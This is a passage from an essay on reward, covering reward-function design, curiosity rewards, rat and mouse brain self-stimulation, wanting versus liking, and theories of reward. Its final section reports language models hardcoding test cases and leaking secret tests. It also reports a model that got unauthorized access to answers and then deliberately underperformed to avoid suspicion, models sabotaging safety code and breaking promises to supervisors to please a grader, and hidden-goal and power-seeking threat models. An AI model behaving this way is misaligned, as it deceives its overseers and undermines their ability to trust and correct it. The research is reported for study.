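Booth and colleagues' results also complicate the original experiment. In their version, the best reward function for the simple learner with a discount factor of 0.99 was −0.05 when hungry and 0.5 when fed, with no thirst penalty. This may be because their agents trained for 400,000 steps in total, against 75,000 in the original, and by Sorg and colleagues' account a learner with more time needs less help. The best reward function therefore doesn't always include a reward for relieving thirst, even when the agent needs water in order to eat.

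A reward function that works with only one algorithm is a problem for an engineer who wants to compare algorithms fairly. It may not be a problem for an animal, since a mouse's reward function only has to work with a mouse's brain. The optimal reward function is likewise defined as the best one for a particular agent.

### Letting machines search for rewards

Testing every candidate is practical only when a reward function consists of a few numbers. Newer systems have a language model write reward functions as code. *R²E* (2026) describes Eureka as the landmark system. Eureka writes several reward functions, trains an agent on each, examines the results and writes improved versions, all without human involvement. *R²E* divides the work among parallel roles to make the candidates more varied.

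Training a new agent for each candidate reward function takes the most computation. *RF-Agent* (2026) organizes the candidates as a tree and searches the more promising branches, but it still needs many training runs. *EvoNav* (2026), which designs rewards for robot navigation, eliminates poor candidates first with simple analytical rules, then with approximate trials that need little computation. It runs full training only for the candidates that remain.

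*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) describes another method, which improves the reward function during a single life, whereas the earlier simulations kept it fixed from birth. The method adjusts the reward function step by step in whichever direction raises the designer's objective. The agent still doesn't choose its own reward, because the designer sets that objective.

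### Curiosity and other general-purpose rewards

Other researchers skip the search and write down a reward that they hope will be useful almost anywhere. The research agenda *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, September 2026) reviews the main proposals and how each can go wrong.

The simplest curiosity reward is prediction error, the gap between what the agent expected to see and what it saw. This differs from reward prediction error. An agent with this reward can get stuck watching random noise, which never becomes predictable. Rewarding learning progress, the fall in prediction error as the agent learns, avoids this problem. Suppose the error is 5 both in front of a screen full of static and in an unfamiliar room. After some learning, it is still 5 at the screen but has dropped to 3 in the room. An agent rewarded for prediction error at first receives the same reward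 in both places, then more at the screen. An agent rewarded for learning progress receives 0 at the screen and 2 in the room.

Empowerment rewards an agent for having control over what happens next. Its on-policy form is:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

H measures uncertainty in bits, s is the present state, A the action and S′ the next state. The first term is large when many different things could happen next, and the second is small when the agent's action determines which one happens. In the middle of an open grid, four moves lead to four different squares, so an agent that picks among them evenly has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. At a dead end where it can only leave or stay, the maximum is 1 bit. But an agent can also get a high score by endlessly flipping a switch with many settings, which Belikov calls "camping on a toy". Similarly, two agents that can message each other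 can each get the full reward by sending arbitrary symbols and receiving predictable replies.

The same weakness appears in other rewards based on information. An agent rewarded for learning about the hidden state of the world can keep throwing a die, because it learns something new from every throw. In skill discovery, the agent receives a random code and earns reward if its behaviour reveals which code it got. It can earn this reward without exploring, by taking one small step in a different direction for each code. Combining rewards, such as adding a bonus for reaching distant states, can help. Belikov warns that even then an agent may find a limited set of rewarding behaviours and cycle through them indefinitely.

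Belikov doubts that changing the agent can solve the problem, and proposes changing the environment instead. In the planned experiment, every action uses energy, and an agent that is low on energy moves weakly and erratically. Food restores energy but earns no reward. Since erratic movement reduces control, an agent rewarded for empowerment should learn to leave its toy and look for food. In the homeostatic model, by contrast, reward comes directly from restoring the body. Nobody has yet reported whether the proposal works, and an agent that discounts the future heavily might play until it is too weak to reach the food.

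The box experiment suggests that the agent's reward can be part of the solution. Some candidate reward functions produced agents that fixated on opening boxes and neglected eating. Selection by fitness rejected these in favour of one that balanced opening boxes with eating, though the right balance may be different in another environment.

### What the simulations leave out

Singh and colleagues' candidate reward functions differed in four or seven numbers, and the worm experiments searched over two or three weights. The researchers chose what those numbers could depend on, and they included the bonus for neglected actions because they expected it to help. Their search could set the size of the penalty for thirst, but they had already decided that the agent would sense thirst. Evolution also had to produce the sensors, such as the neurons that monitor the concentration of the blood.

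The researchers also wrote the fitness function. Mathewson thinks evolving reward functions might work but take a long time, and points out that this only moves the designer's problem back a step, since somebody still has to decide what the artificial agents need. Natural selection works without a fitness score. Animals either leave descendants or don't, and what helps them do so depends on rivals, predators and mates that are also evolving, whereas Singh and colleagues' agents lived alone.

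They checked every candidate on a list, with no population, inheritance or mutation, so their procedure wasn't evolutionary either. It shows which reward function would win if it arose, but not whether small inherited changes would lead to it. They might not, because the peak in the thirst penalty is narrow, and a penalty that is slightly too strong can be worse than none.

Finally, the simulations barely modelled the agents' bodies. Hunger returned after one step however much an agent had eaten, and no agent could starve, die of thirst or fall into a trap while exploring. The bird with the hidden worm did best when its reward function gave far more weight to trying neglected actions than to eating. If some of the corridors had contained predators, the best weight on exploring would probably have been much lower.

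## Brain self-stimulation and whether agents want the reward signal

Singh and colleagues' simulated agents could raise their reward only by changing their circumstances, for example by drinking or opening a box. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University reported an experiment in which rats had a shortcut. Pressing a lever sent current through a wire directly into the rat's brain, and some rats kept pressing for hours.

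### Pressing a lever for current

Olds found the effect by accident. According to an account quoted in *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), he had meant to stimulate a region that controls sleep, but one electrode missed. The rat with that electrode kept returning to the corner of its box where it had received the current. Olds then withheld food from the rat for a day and put it on a T-shaped track, with food at both ends and stimulation halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to go to the halfway point and always stopped there without going on to the food.

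The 1954 experiment used 15 rats with electrodes in different parts of the brain. Each rat had three hours a day with the lever connected, then half an hour with it disconnected. As NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains, the researchers divided this time into 30-second intervals and counted those in which the rat pressed the lever at least once. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation* gives the results by electrode site, including these four.

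| Electrode site | Rats | Intervals with a press, current on | Intervals with a press, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Cingulate cortex | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Caudate nucleus | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

The current was a powerful reward in the septal area, near the front of the brain, and made no difference in the caudate nucleus. The two rats stimulated in the medial geniculate pressed the lever only when it delivered no current, so the current was probably unpleasant there.

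This measure can't show how fast the rats pressed, since one press in an interval counts as much as thirty. Olds's first lever-pressing rat pressed about once every five seconds, or 720 times an hour. When Olds turned off the current, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. A later paper, *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958), reports about 5,000 presses an hour for electrodes at the back of the hypothalamus and up to 7,000 for one part of the midbrain, compared with five or fewer when the lever had no effect. One rat kept up more than 2,000 an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again. To reach a lever, rats also crossed a grid that shocked their feet, and they tolerated more pain for the current than rats that hadn't eaten for a day did for food.

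At some electrode sites, the body's needs still affected how often a rat pressed the lever. One rat pressed three times as often when hungry, but only when the current was weak. Another, with an electrode in the septal area, pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had the lever for one hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had the lever for 24 hours.

Olds thought the results refuted the idea that reward is always a reduction in drive, partly because stimulation at some rewarding sites also made rats eat more. The homeostatic model can still be correct, because it describes how the brain normally produces a reward signal, and an electric current may produce the same signal without any change in the body.

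The rats didn't always want as much current as they could get. Stein and Ray (1959) gave rats two levers that delivered the same stimulation, but one slightly raised the current for the next press and the other lowered it. The rats switched between levers and kept the current within a fairly narrow range. A stronger current isn't necessarily a stronger reward, so the rats may still have been maximizing the reward signal. Olds found that in the middle of the hypothalamus, turning up the current could slow a rat's pressing, apparently because the current spread to neighbouring cells with the opposite effect.

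### Driving dopamine neurons with light

Electric current excites all kinds of cells around the electrode, whereas light can activate dopamine neurons alone. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) engineered dopamine neurons in mice to respond to light and let the mice turn on the light by pressing a lever. The mice learned to press without ever receiving food or water for it. Their pressing didn't tail off as it does for food, and they changed their rate when the researchers changed the number of presses required. In *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons*, Ilango, Kesner and colleagues (2014) found that mice also quickly learned to stimulate dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, and soon cut back when the light no longer came on.

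If dopamine carries the prediction error, the light sets the error directly and bypasses the reward. With cheese, the error shrinks as the mouse's prediction approaches the value of the cheese. If light instead forces an error of 1 at every press and the learning rate is 0.5, the prediction rises to 0.5, then 1, then 1.5, and would keep rising without limit. Something in a real brain must prevent this. The small dips that Campbell and colleagues saw when an expected pulse didn't come suggest that the brain can partly predict the light and treat it like a reward.

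A mouse that can press a lever to stimulate its own dopamine neurons with light has some of the control that Sutton and Barto's boundary between agent and environment is meant to rule out. The light acts after the critic's computation, so the mouse controls the teaching signal without changing the rule that normally produces it.

These experiments show that researchers can change behaviour by driving the teaching signal directly, but not that a mouse wants the signal. A pulse of dopamine may simply strengthen whatever the mouse has just done. The AI researcher Alex Turner also distinguishes between strengthening behaviour and being wanted when he discusses reward in trained AI systems. In Olds's maze experiments, rats got faster on the first run of each day, before receiving any current, going from over 100 seconds on the first day to 12 on the fourth. That rules out the idea that they ran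 only because a recent jolt had excited them, but stored values for each turn in the maze would produce the same improvement even if the rats didn't want the signal. The devaluation test could help, but it requires an outcome that an animal can get tired of.

### People with electrodes

People can at least describe what the stimulation is like. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) reports on a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. She discovered that the stimulation also produced erotic sensations. According to the report, as quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at the worst point she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. The finger she used to turn the dial developed a chronic ulcer. Several times she begged her family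 to limit her access to the device, and each time she soon demanded it back.

She evidently enjoyed the stimulation, at least at first. But *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, which describes two patients, concludes that people will stimulate some parts of the brain at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

### Wanting and liking

*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the evidence that the brain handles wanting a reward and liking it separately. The paper uses "wanting" to mean a pull toward a reward or its cues, and a person may not be aware of this pull. Liking is the pleasure of getting the reward.

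Researchers measure liking in rats by facial expression. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do. Berridge expected rats without dopamine to stop licking their lips. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in their striatum no longer ate, drank or pursued any other reward, but they still reacted normally when sugar solution ran into their mouths. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats work harder for food without increasing their signs of pleasure when they ate it.

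A facial reaction to sugar may not capture every kind of pleasure, but studies of people have found similar results. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want a reward but not how much they like it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, rate milkshakes as highly as people without the disease.

In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for saline. They insisted that both buttons gave them a placebo and that they were trying the two equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. The dose was too low to cause any pleasure they could report or any detectable change in heart function.

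A rat that presses a lever 5,000 times an hour may therefore not feel pleasure with each press, and its pressing does not show that a brain's reward signal measures pleasure.

### The puzzle of reward

In standard reinforcement learning, the reward signal both teaches the agent and defines what it is trying to maximize. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) states the reward hypothesis in terms of a "received scalar signal", which covers both jobs. Nobody needs to separate the two jobs for a chess program, but the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx argues in *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026) that in people they have different requirements. A teaching signal should be simple enough for innate circuits to produce, such as a response to sugar, but a person may be trying to prove a theorem or raise a happy child. De Font-Reaulx calls the difficulty of finding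 one thing that does both jobs the puzzle of reward.

**Nativism** identifies reward with innate signals triggered by things like food, sex and injury. It explains well how reward teaches, and self-stimulation supports it, because stimulating the signal directly is enough to produce learning. One of De Font-Reaulx's two objections to nativism as an account of what people want is that it reduces every motive to a desire for these signals, so that a scientist cares about the truth only as a means to more of them.

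A nativist could reply that the list of innate rewards may include curiosity and affection, since Singh and colleagues' simulations suggest that evolution could make exploring as much a primary reward as eating. But a longer list wouldn't account for the finch's standard for a good song, which came partly from its tutor.

De Font-Reaulx's other objection is that if the signal is the goal, the best possible life consists of pressing a button that produces it, which AI researchers call wireheading. Yet people regard this behaviour as a disorder, and can often resist milder versions of it, such as endless scrolling through bad news. The objection is weak for rats, since Olds's rats did press the button and ignored food to do it. Its strength for people depends on why they would refuse. *Reward Function Design*, an introduction to the subject, points out that a learner with foresight judges its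 plans by learned values, which can differ from the true reward in unfamiliar situations. Someone who has never had an electrode would not have learned to value it highly, and might refuse for that reason alone. If so, resistance should collapse once the person has tried it, as roughly happened with Portenoy and colleagues' patient.

On the **goal-based view**, reward is the achievement of one's final goals, including goals acquired during life. The view draws on Juechems and Summerfield's work and on experiments in which meeting an arbitrary goal acted as a reward. It accounts naturally for the scientist, but de Font-Reaulx objects that it leads to a regress. People presumably acquire new final goals by learning, and learning needs a target that makes some results better than others. On this view, that target would itself be a final goal, so the first goals still need an explanation.

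I don't think the regress defeats the view, because not all learning works by pursuing a target. Nothing suggests that a young finch tries out several songs and memorizes the one that brings the most reward, and the imitation of other people's goals that *On the origin of the reward function* proposes needn't work that way either. Innate goals could also stop the regress, though the view would then depend on nativism.

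Self-stimulation is harder to explain on the goal-based view. Rossi and colleagues' mice learned to press a lever even though pressing it met no goal they had before the experiment. Even if they acquired the goal of getting the light, they could do so only after learning from the light, so that earlier learning must have come from something simpler than a satisfied goal.

### Reward signals as evidence

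In De Font-Reaulx's own answer, **evidentialism**, the mind learns from an innate reward signal but tries to maximize something else, a hidden quantity called basic value. The signal is evidence of that quantity. De Font-Reaulx compares this to vision, where the brain uses signals from the retina to estimate how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the object and not the retina.

Formally, an unknown parameter θ determines the basic value u of each step. The agent never observes u, but it receives signals whose probabilities depend on θ and uses them to update its beliefs about θ by Bayes' rule. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* studies a related problem, in which an agent can estimate its reward only by running experiments that may be costly.

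Suppose an agent thinks an unfamiliar fruit is equally likely to be good, with a basic value of 1, or worthless, with a basic value of 0. Good fruit produces a reward signal 90% of the time and worthless fruit 10% of the time. The agent bites and gets the signal:

P(good | signal) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

The agent's estimate of the fruit's value rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If it knows that an electrode will produce the signal whatever it eats, the probability of the signal is 1 in both cases, and the estimate stays at (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.5. An agent that reasons this way has no motive to wirehead, because it would only be giving itself false evidence.

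Learning also works without Bayes' rule. An ordinary temporal difference learner can treat the signal o as its reward and, in simple environments where it stores a separate value for each state, still arrive at the correct values if the signal is right on average for each state s, action a and next state s′:

E[ o | s, a, s′ ] = u(s, a, s′)

The condition fails if a signal is misleading in a consistent direction. De Font-Reaulx's example is a creature whose basic value is healthy eating but whose signal responds to sugar. If a sweet has a basic value of 0.2 but always produces a signal of 1, the learner settles on a value of 1, and more practice won't correct the error.

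Reflection can change how much an agent values something without a new reward signal. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of wanting a donut, reading that it contains 600 calories, and wanting it less before taking a bite. This example doesn't favour evidentialism in particular, because a planner with a fixed reward function would also assign the donut a lower value if it predicted worse consequences from eating it.

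### Does compulsive pressing count against evidentialism?

Olds's rats don't count against it, because a rat has no way to know about the electrode. As far as the rat can tell, pressing the lever is extremely good for it. Animals discount some misleading signals when their bodies supply other evidence, as in Liu and colleagues' sham-drinking experiment. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus made no such adjustment and kept pressing at the same rate for months. The current may act after the stage at which the brain corrects such signals.

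People are harder for de Font-Reaulx's account to explain. It implies that Portenoy and colleagues' patient should have been able to discount her sensations, because she knew exactly where they came from. Many people with addictions also understand what a drug does to them, sincerely want to stop, and still take it.

Evidentialism could easily account for addiction if people took drugs mainly to escape withdrawal, since the relief is real. Robinson and Berridge argue that this can't be the whole explanation. Withdrawal from cocaine is often fairly mild and short, and people relapse months after it has ended. Habit can't fully explain addiction either, because people with addictions keep finding new ways to raise money and locate a seller, which takes planning with the drug as the goal. In Robinson and Berridge's theory, repeated use makes the dopamine system of some people overreact to drug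 cues, causing surges of wanting that can continue for years without any increase in liking.

One defence of evidentialism is that it describes what the mind aims at, and minds can fail. The patient's craving would then be like a visual illusion in which one of two equal lines still looks longer to someone who knows they are equal, and her pleas to have the device taken away would be her corrected judgement. But someone who knows about the illusion can easily act on that knowledge, for example by cutting two strings to the same length to match the lines. The patient couldn't act on her judgement for long. The defence also makes the theory hard to test if every case of compulsion counts as a malfunction.

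Another defence uses the distinction between wanting and liking. Perhaps the drug drives behaviour directly, without misleading the mind about value. The cocaine users who thought both buttons were worthless fit this description. But de Font-Reaulx defines basic value as a quantity that drives motivation in proportion to its size. By that definition, a mind that wants the drug more must represent it as more valuable, whatever the person says. De Font-Reaulx would have to loosen the definition to use this defence.

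In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, mice poked their noses into a port to stimulate their own dopamine neurons, and every third stimulation came with a foot shock. Some mice soon gave up and others carried on, although the two groups had earlier worked about equally hard for the stimulation when the number of pokes required kept rising. An account based only on how much value an animal assigns to the stimulation would have to explain why the groups responded differently to the shocks.

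Researchers could test evidentialism directly by varying what people know about the signal. They could give volunteers a drug that boosts dopamine while the volunteers choose among unfamiliar images, and tell only half of them that the drug might make some images seem better than they are. If evidentialism is right, the informed half should develop weaker preferences. If both halves develop equally strong preferences, the signal shapes preferences regardless of what people believe about it, and evidentialism would apply only to later reflection.

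Even a positive result would not settle what the signals are evidence of. De Font-Reaulx says that basic value needn't correspond to anything in the world, and imagines Kurt, who spends his life pursuing holiness. That pursuit can explain what Kurt does even if nothing is holy. But calling a signal misleading implies that it misrepresents some fact. For a thirsty mouse, that fact is plausibly the concentration of its blood, which a physiologist can measure. If nothing is holy, a signal that makes Kurt feel close to holiness is no more misleading when an electrode produces it than when prayer does.

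## Language models trained on rewards their designers set

A language model may know a great deal about reward before it receives any. It first learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text, which includes textbooks on reinforcement learning, papers on how companies train models, and stories about machines that cheat. Its designers then train it by reinforcement learning. Animals have not read about reward beforehand, and a rat with an electrode in its brain has no way to know what the wire does. This difference affects what a model can learn from the training.

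### Where the number comes from

In this training, the state is the text so far. An action adds a little more text or, if the model can use tools, runs a command. The reward usually arrives once, when the model has finished.

For many tasks the reward comes from human judgement. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes the usual method. People compare two attempts and choose the better one, and a program learns a scoring function R that predicts their choices:

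P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

If R gives one answer a score of 2 and another a score of 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer the first 73% of the time. Training adjusts R until the formula's predictions fit the choices people made. The trained R, called a reward model, can then score millions of answers that nobody has read.

In mathematics and programming, software can often check a model's answer. Kyars, in *What is RLVR?*, uses the name "reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards" for training on signals such as the result of running code or validating a proof. A coding task might give a reward of 1 if the model's code passes every unit test and 0 otherwise. A unit test runs code on a known input and compares the output with the correct one. Designers can add conditions, such as rewarding a test the model writes for a known bug only if it fails on the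 faulty code and passes on the repaired code.

Designers can also write down principles and have another model judge how well each answer follows them, a method called Constitutional AI. The reward then depends on both the principles and how the judging model interprets them.

The reward has much the same effect whatever its source. In one common method, the model answers a question several times, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so the passing answers count as +0.5 and the failing ones as −0.5. If all four pass, each counts as 0 and the model learns nothing from them. The average has the same role as the prediction in a reward prediction error.

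In all of these methods, people set the rule for rewarding what the model writes or does, and a program outside the model normally computes the reward. Nothing in these methods corresponds to an animal's thirst or sodium level, so the thousandth correct proof gets the same reward as the first.

### High scores without good work

Unit tests check a program on particular inputs. If the tests for an addition program are 2 + 3 and 10 + 4, a program that returns 5 for the first and 14 for the second earns the full reward without adding anything. This is called reward hacking. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, an analysis by the AI risk nonprofit Redwood Research, reports that current models routinely hardcode test cases in this way, train on the data meant for testing, and play down problems in their work.

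*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, tested whether models would find such loopholes without being told to look for them. It describes four training games, each with a different weakness, such as a flawed measure of success or letting the model evaluate itself. The models often learned to exploit the weakness.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of cheating by the most capable models. When the evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. An Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because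 a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Learning to cheat on one kind of task can also change a model's behaviour elsewhere. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment in which they gave a model information about how to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests, for example by sabotaging code for safety research.

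A remedy called inoculation prompting gives a clue to why this happens. During training, the designers tell the model that cheating is acceptable on these tasks. The model still cheats and gets the same reward, but the bad behaviour spreads much less. Because the model has learned about cheating from text, the instruction changes how it interprets its own cheating, and the reward strengthens a different tendency. The remedy is only partial, and Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which models trained this way still generalized badly.

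### When raters score means as ends

A reward model can go wrong even if nobody cheats and every rater is sincere. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) begins with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. Her choice alone doesn't show whether she enjoys vegetables or dislikes them and wants to be healthy. In the first case the assistant should cook more vegetables, and in the second it should look for healthier ice cream.

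In reinforcement learning terms, the assistant can't tell reward from value. Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states to show how much harm this can do. An agent waits in a common state, where the reward is 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds, say, once in 98 steps on average. It then reaches a state that is a means to its goal, where the reward is −1. It can stay there indefinitely or move on to the goal, which gives a reward of 100 and immediately sends it back to the common state.

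With these numbers, a round trip takes 100 steps on average and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or 0.99 per step. The worst plan is to reach the means and stay there, which earns −1 per step. Suppose a reward model weights the true reward at 97% and the value of each state at 3%.

| State | True reward | Value, compared with the common state | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 97.02 | 1.94 |
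| Goal | 100 | 99.01 | 99.97 |

The means has almost as much value as the goal because it is one step away from it. A round trip earns (1.94 + 99.97) / 100 = 1.02 per step under the learned reward, but staying at the means earns 1.94 per step. The agent that maximizes the learned reward therefore follows the worst possible plan, even though the goal still has by far the highest learned reward.

The usual training method can produce an error much larger than 3%. Suppose raters compare two single steps from the same starting point and prefer the one that leads to a more promising state. The method treats their preference as a judgment of reward alone, so it assigns that state a higher reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons of this kind, the learned reward equals the value function apart from a constant. When raters compare longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture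 of reward and value.

An agent trained on human comparisons did something similar in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment begins with the patient resisting a compulsion for a minute or so, and professional raters would rightly approve of that step. But a cured patient leaves, so the AI could get more reward by repeating the first exercise forever.

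A penalty for thirst helped Singh and colleagues' simulated animals eat more, which seems to contradict this. But the researchers scored every candidate reward function by how much food its agents ate, and nobody scores a reward model this way before a language model trains on it. Rewarding a means is also most dangerous when the goal is hard to revisit and the means is easy to repeat. In the grid with food and water, an agent could return to the food any number of times.

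The fix Van Roy describes assumes that raters judge a clip by the reward in it plus the value of the state it ends in, and learns the two separately. This should help, but Marklund and colleagues doubt that any method will separate reward from value perfectly, and in their example a small remaining error is enough to cause the problem.

### Does a trained model want its reward?

An agent stuck on a ladder is doing what it is rewarded for, but it may not be trying to get reward. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that agents usually aren't.

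Turner argues that reward shapes a learner during training without becoming its optimization target. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as those for recognizing trash and reaching for it. These computations concern trash and not the button, so the robot comes to put trash away. It may later work out that it could press the button itself. But it would foresee that doing so would train it to press the button more and collect less trash, which an agent that cares about trash has a reason to avoid.

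Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want high reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets reward only when trash goes in the can, a robot that wants trash in the can scores as well as one that wants reward. Similarly, evolution selected for fitness, but people mostly want food, sex and company.

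As evidence of reward hacking accumulated, many people concluded that Turner's 2022 claim was wrong. Turner replied in 2025 that the term "reward hacking" covers both specification gaming and pursuing the reward signal itself. In specification gaming, an AI finds an unintended way to complete a task, as in the addition program. An AI pursuing the signal might instead overwrite the code that computes it. The 2022 claim was only about pursuing the signal, and nearly all known cases are specification gaming. An Anthropic experiment tried to lead a model step by step toward rewriting its own reward function, and the model did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials.

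Turner concedes that the 2022 argument wrongly assumed a learner would know nothing about reward early in training, and so would have no thoughts about it for training to strengthen. That may be true of a child or a robot, but a language model has such thoughts from the start. It may also have learned the stereotype that clever AIs chase reward, and then act it out. Turner now considers it more likely than in 2022 that a model will pursue the reward signal, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce this on its own. Refuting this prediction would require a model that chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, more than 70% of the time and across varied tasks. The model would also have to interfere with the signal, not merely find a loophole.

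Critics also object that an agent that plans will pursue reward regardless of how it was trained. Some programs are built to do this. AlphaZero, for example, searches for moves that it predicts will lead to a win. A training method that involves no planning can also produce an agent that adapts its behaviour to get reward. Suppose a simple network learns that the left of two levers gives a reward. If the experimenter then stops its training and swaps the levers, it will keep pressing left indefinitely. But if a network has a memory, receives its recent rewards as input, and has practised with many such swaps, it will change to the right lever after a few unrewarded presses, even though its weights stay the same.

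The example shows that simple training methods can produce more than habits. It is weaker evidence about whether a network wants the reward signal itself, because in this task the signal and the payoff are the same. Unlike the network, a language model doesn't normally receive its reward while it works. If it is pursuing reward, it has to rely on what it believes its grader will reward.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

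Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, built a test for reward seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. When the grader rewards helpfulness, a model that aims to help users behaves the same as one that aims for high scores, so the researchers made the two aims conflict.

The researchers couldn't just describe the grader's preferences in a prompt, because a capable model may recognize a test. In one case, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and submitted the code that users were said to prefer. So the researchers trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. One copy of the model read that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and a second copy read the reverse. The documents described only these preferences, not how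 AI models behaved, so the model had no examples to imitate.

The documents had to mention both parties. In early trials, they described only one, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a certain style after reading that European law required it, because the model inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law. The final method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models was trying to please.

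The researchers then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one task, a model had to keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the job. The table shows how often models broke the promise. The last column gives the difference in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives a percentage-point change more weight near 0% or 100% than near 50%.

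| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The documents may have made honesty more prominent in the models' reasoning, since the early version broke promises less often with either set. This effect can't explain the gap between the columns, because both sets discussed honesty.

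Another possible explanation is that later versions absorb new documents better. The researchers tested this using conflicts over coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 evaluations. Later versions followed the grader's preferences more than earlier ones did when these conflicted with the preferences of users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The versions differed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. Training therefore seems to have increased sensitivity to the grader in particular, although the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. A separate open model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted toward the grader's preferences by 33 percentage points on average, and a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points.

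A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was representing a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the corresponding activity in Claude Fable 5, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation had been helping the model score well.

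These results go beyond specification gaming as Turner describes it. The late version of o3 mostly stopped breaking promises once it believed that the grader valued honesty, so a habit of finishing tasks can't fully explain its behavior. But it never tampered with the reward signal, and it may have sought approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding further training, rather than for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count both motives as reward seeking. In their closest case to Turner's test, a user asked for an odd number, accompanying data showed a grader that rewarded even ones, and a late version ignored the user's request. They chose that example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

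In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards, and the effect did not appear. This was a course project, and one failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result. But it does count against assuming that any training on checkable answers makes a model seek reward.

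### Other goals that score equally well

A model that learns to aim at something close to reward may not aim at reward exactly. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of goals that would all lead a model to do well in training, where "fitness" means success at being selected by the training process. One AI might aim for a high reward on the whole task. Another might aim only for the highest return on its present action, meaning the total of the discounted rewards that follow it. When the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, the return is the same for every action, so these two AIs behave identically. A third might aim to be the version the company deploys, whatever its reward.

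Training may not distinguish these goals, just as we can't tell from a finch's song whether the bird finds matching or improving rewarding. Redwood Research proposes an "honest test" in which developers truthfully offer an AI full control of its own weights and training in an isolated setting, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An AI that wants reward now should accept, even if it will be caught. One that wants to be deployed should decline and keep its goal hidden. An AI that doesn't believe the offer will also decline, so declining proves little about an AI's goals.

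If an AI fails a test and developers keep training it until it passes, they may remove its interest in reward or select for an AI that hides that interest better. Redwood Research considers hidden goals more dangerous, because an AI that wants to keep its influence has a reason to seize power once it can.

One reason training may favour any of these goals over thousands of separate habits is that a general strategy gets practice on every task. Suppose a training run has 1,000 steps. Each step adds 1 to the strength of a habit that works only on that step's task. It adds only 0.01 to a general habit of working out what the grader rewards, because the model seldom uses that habit at first. If all the steps come from one task, the specific habit ends at 1,000 and the general one at 10. If the steps are spread evenly over 500 tasks, each specific habit reaches only 2, while the general one still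 reaches 10.

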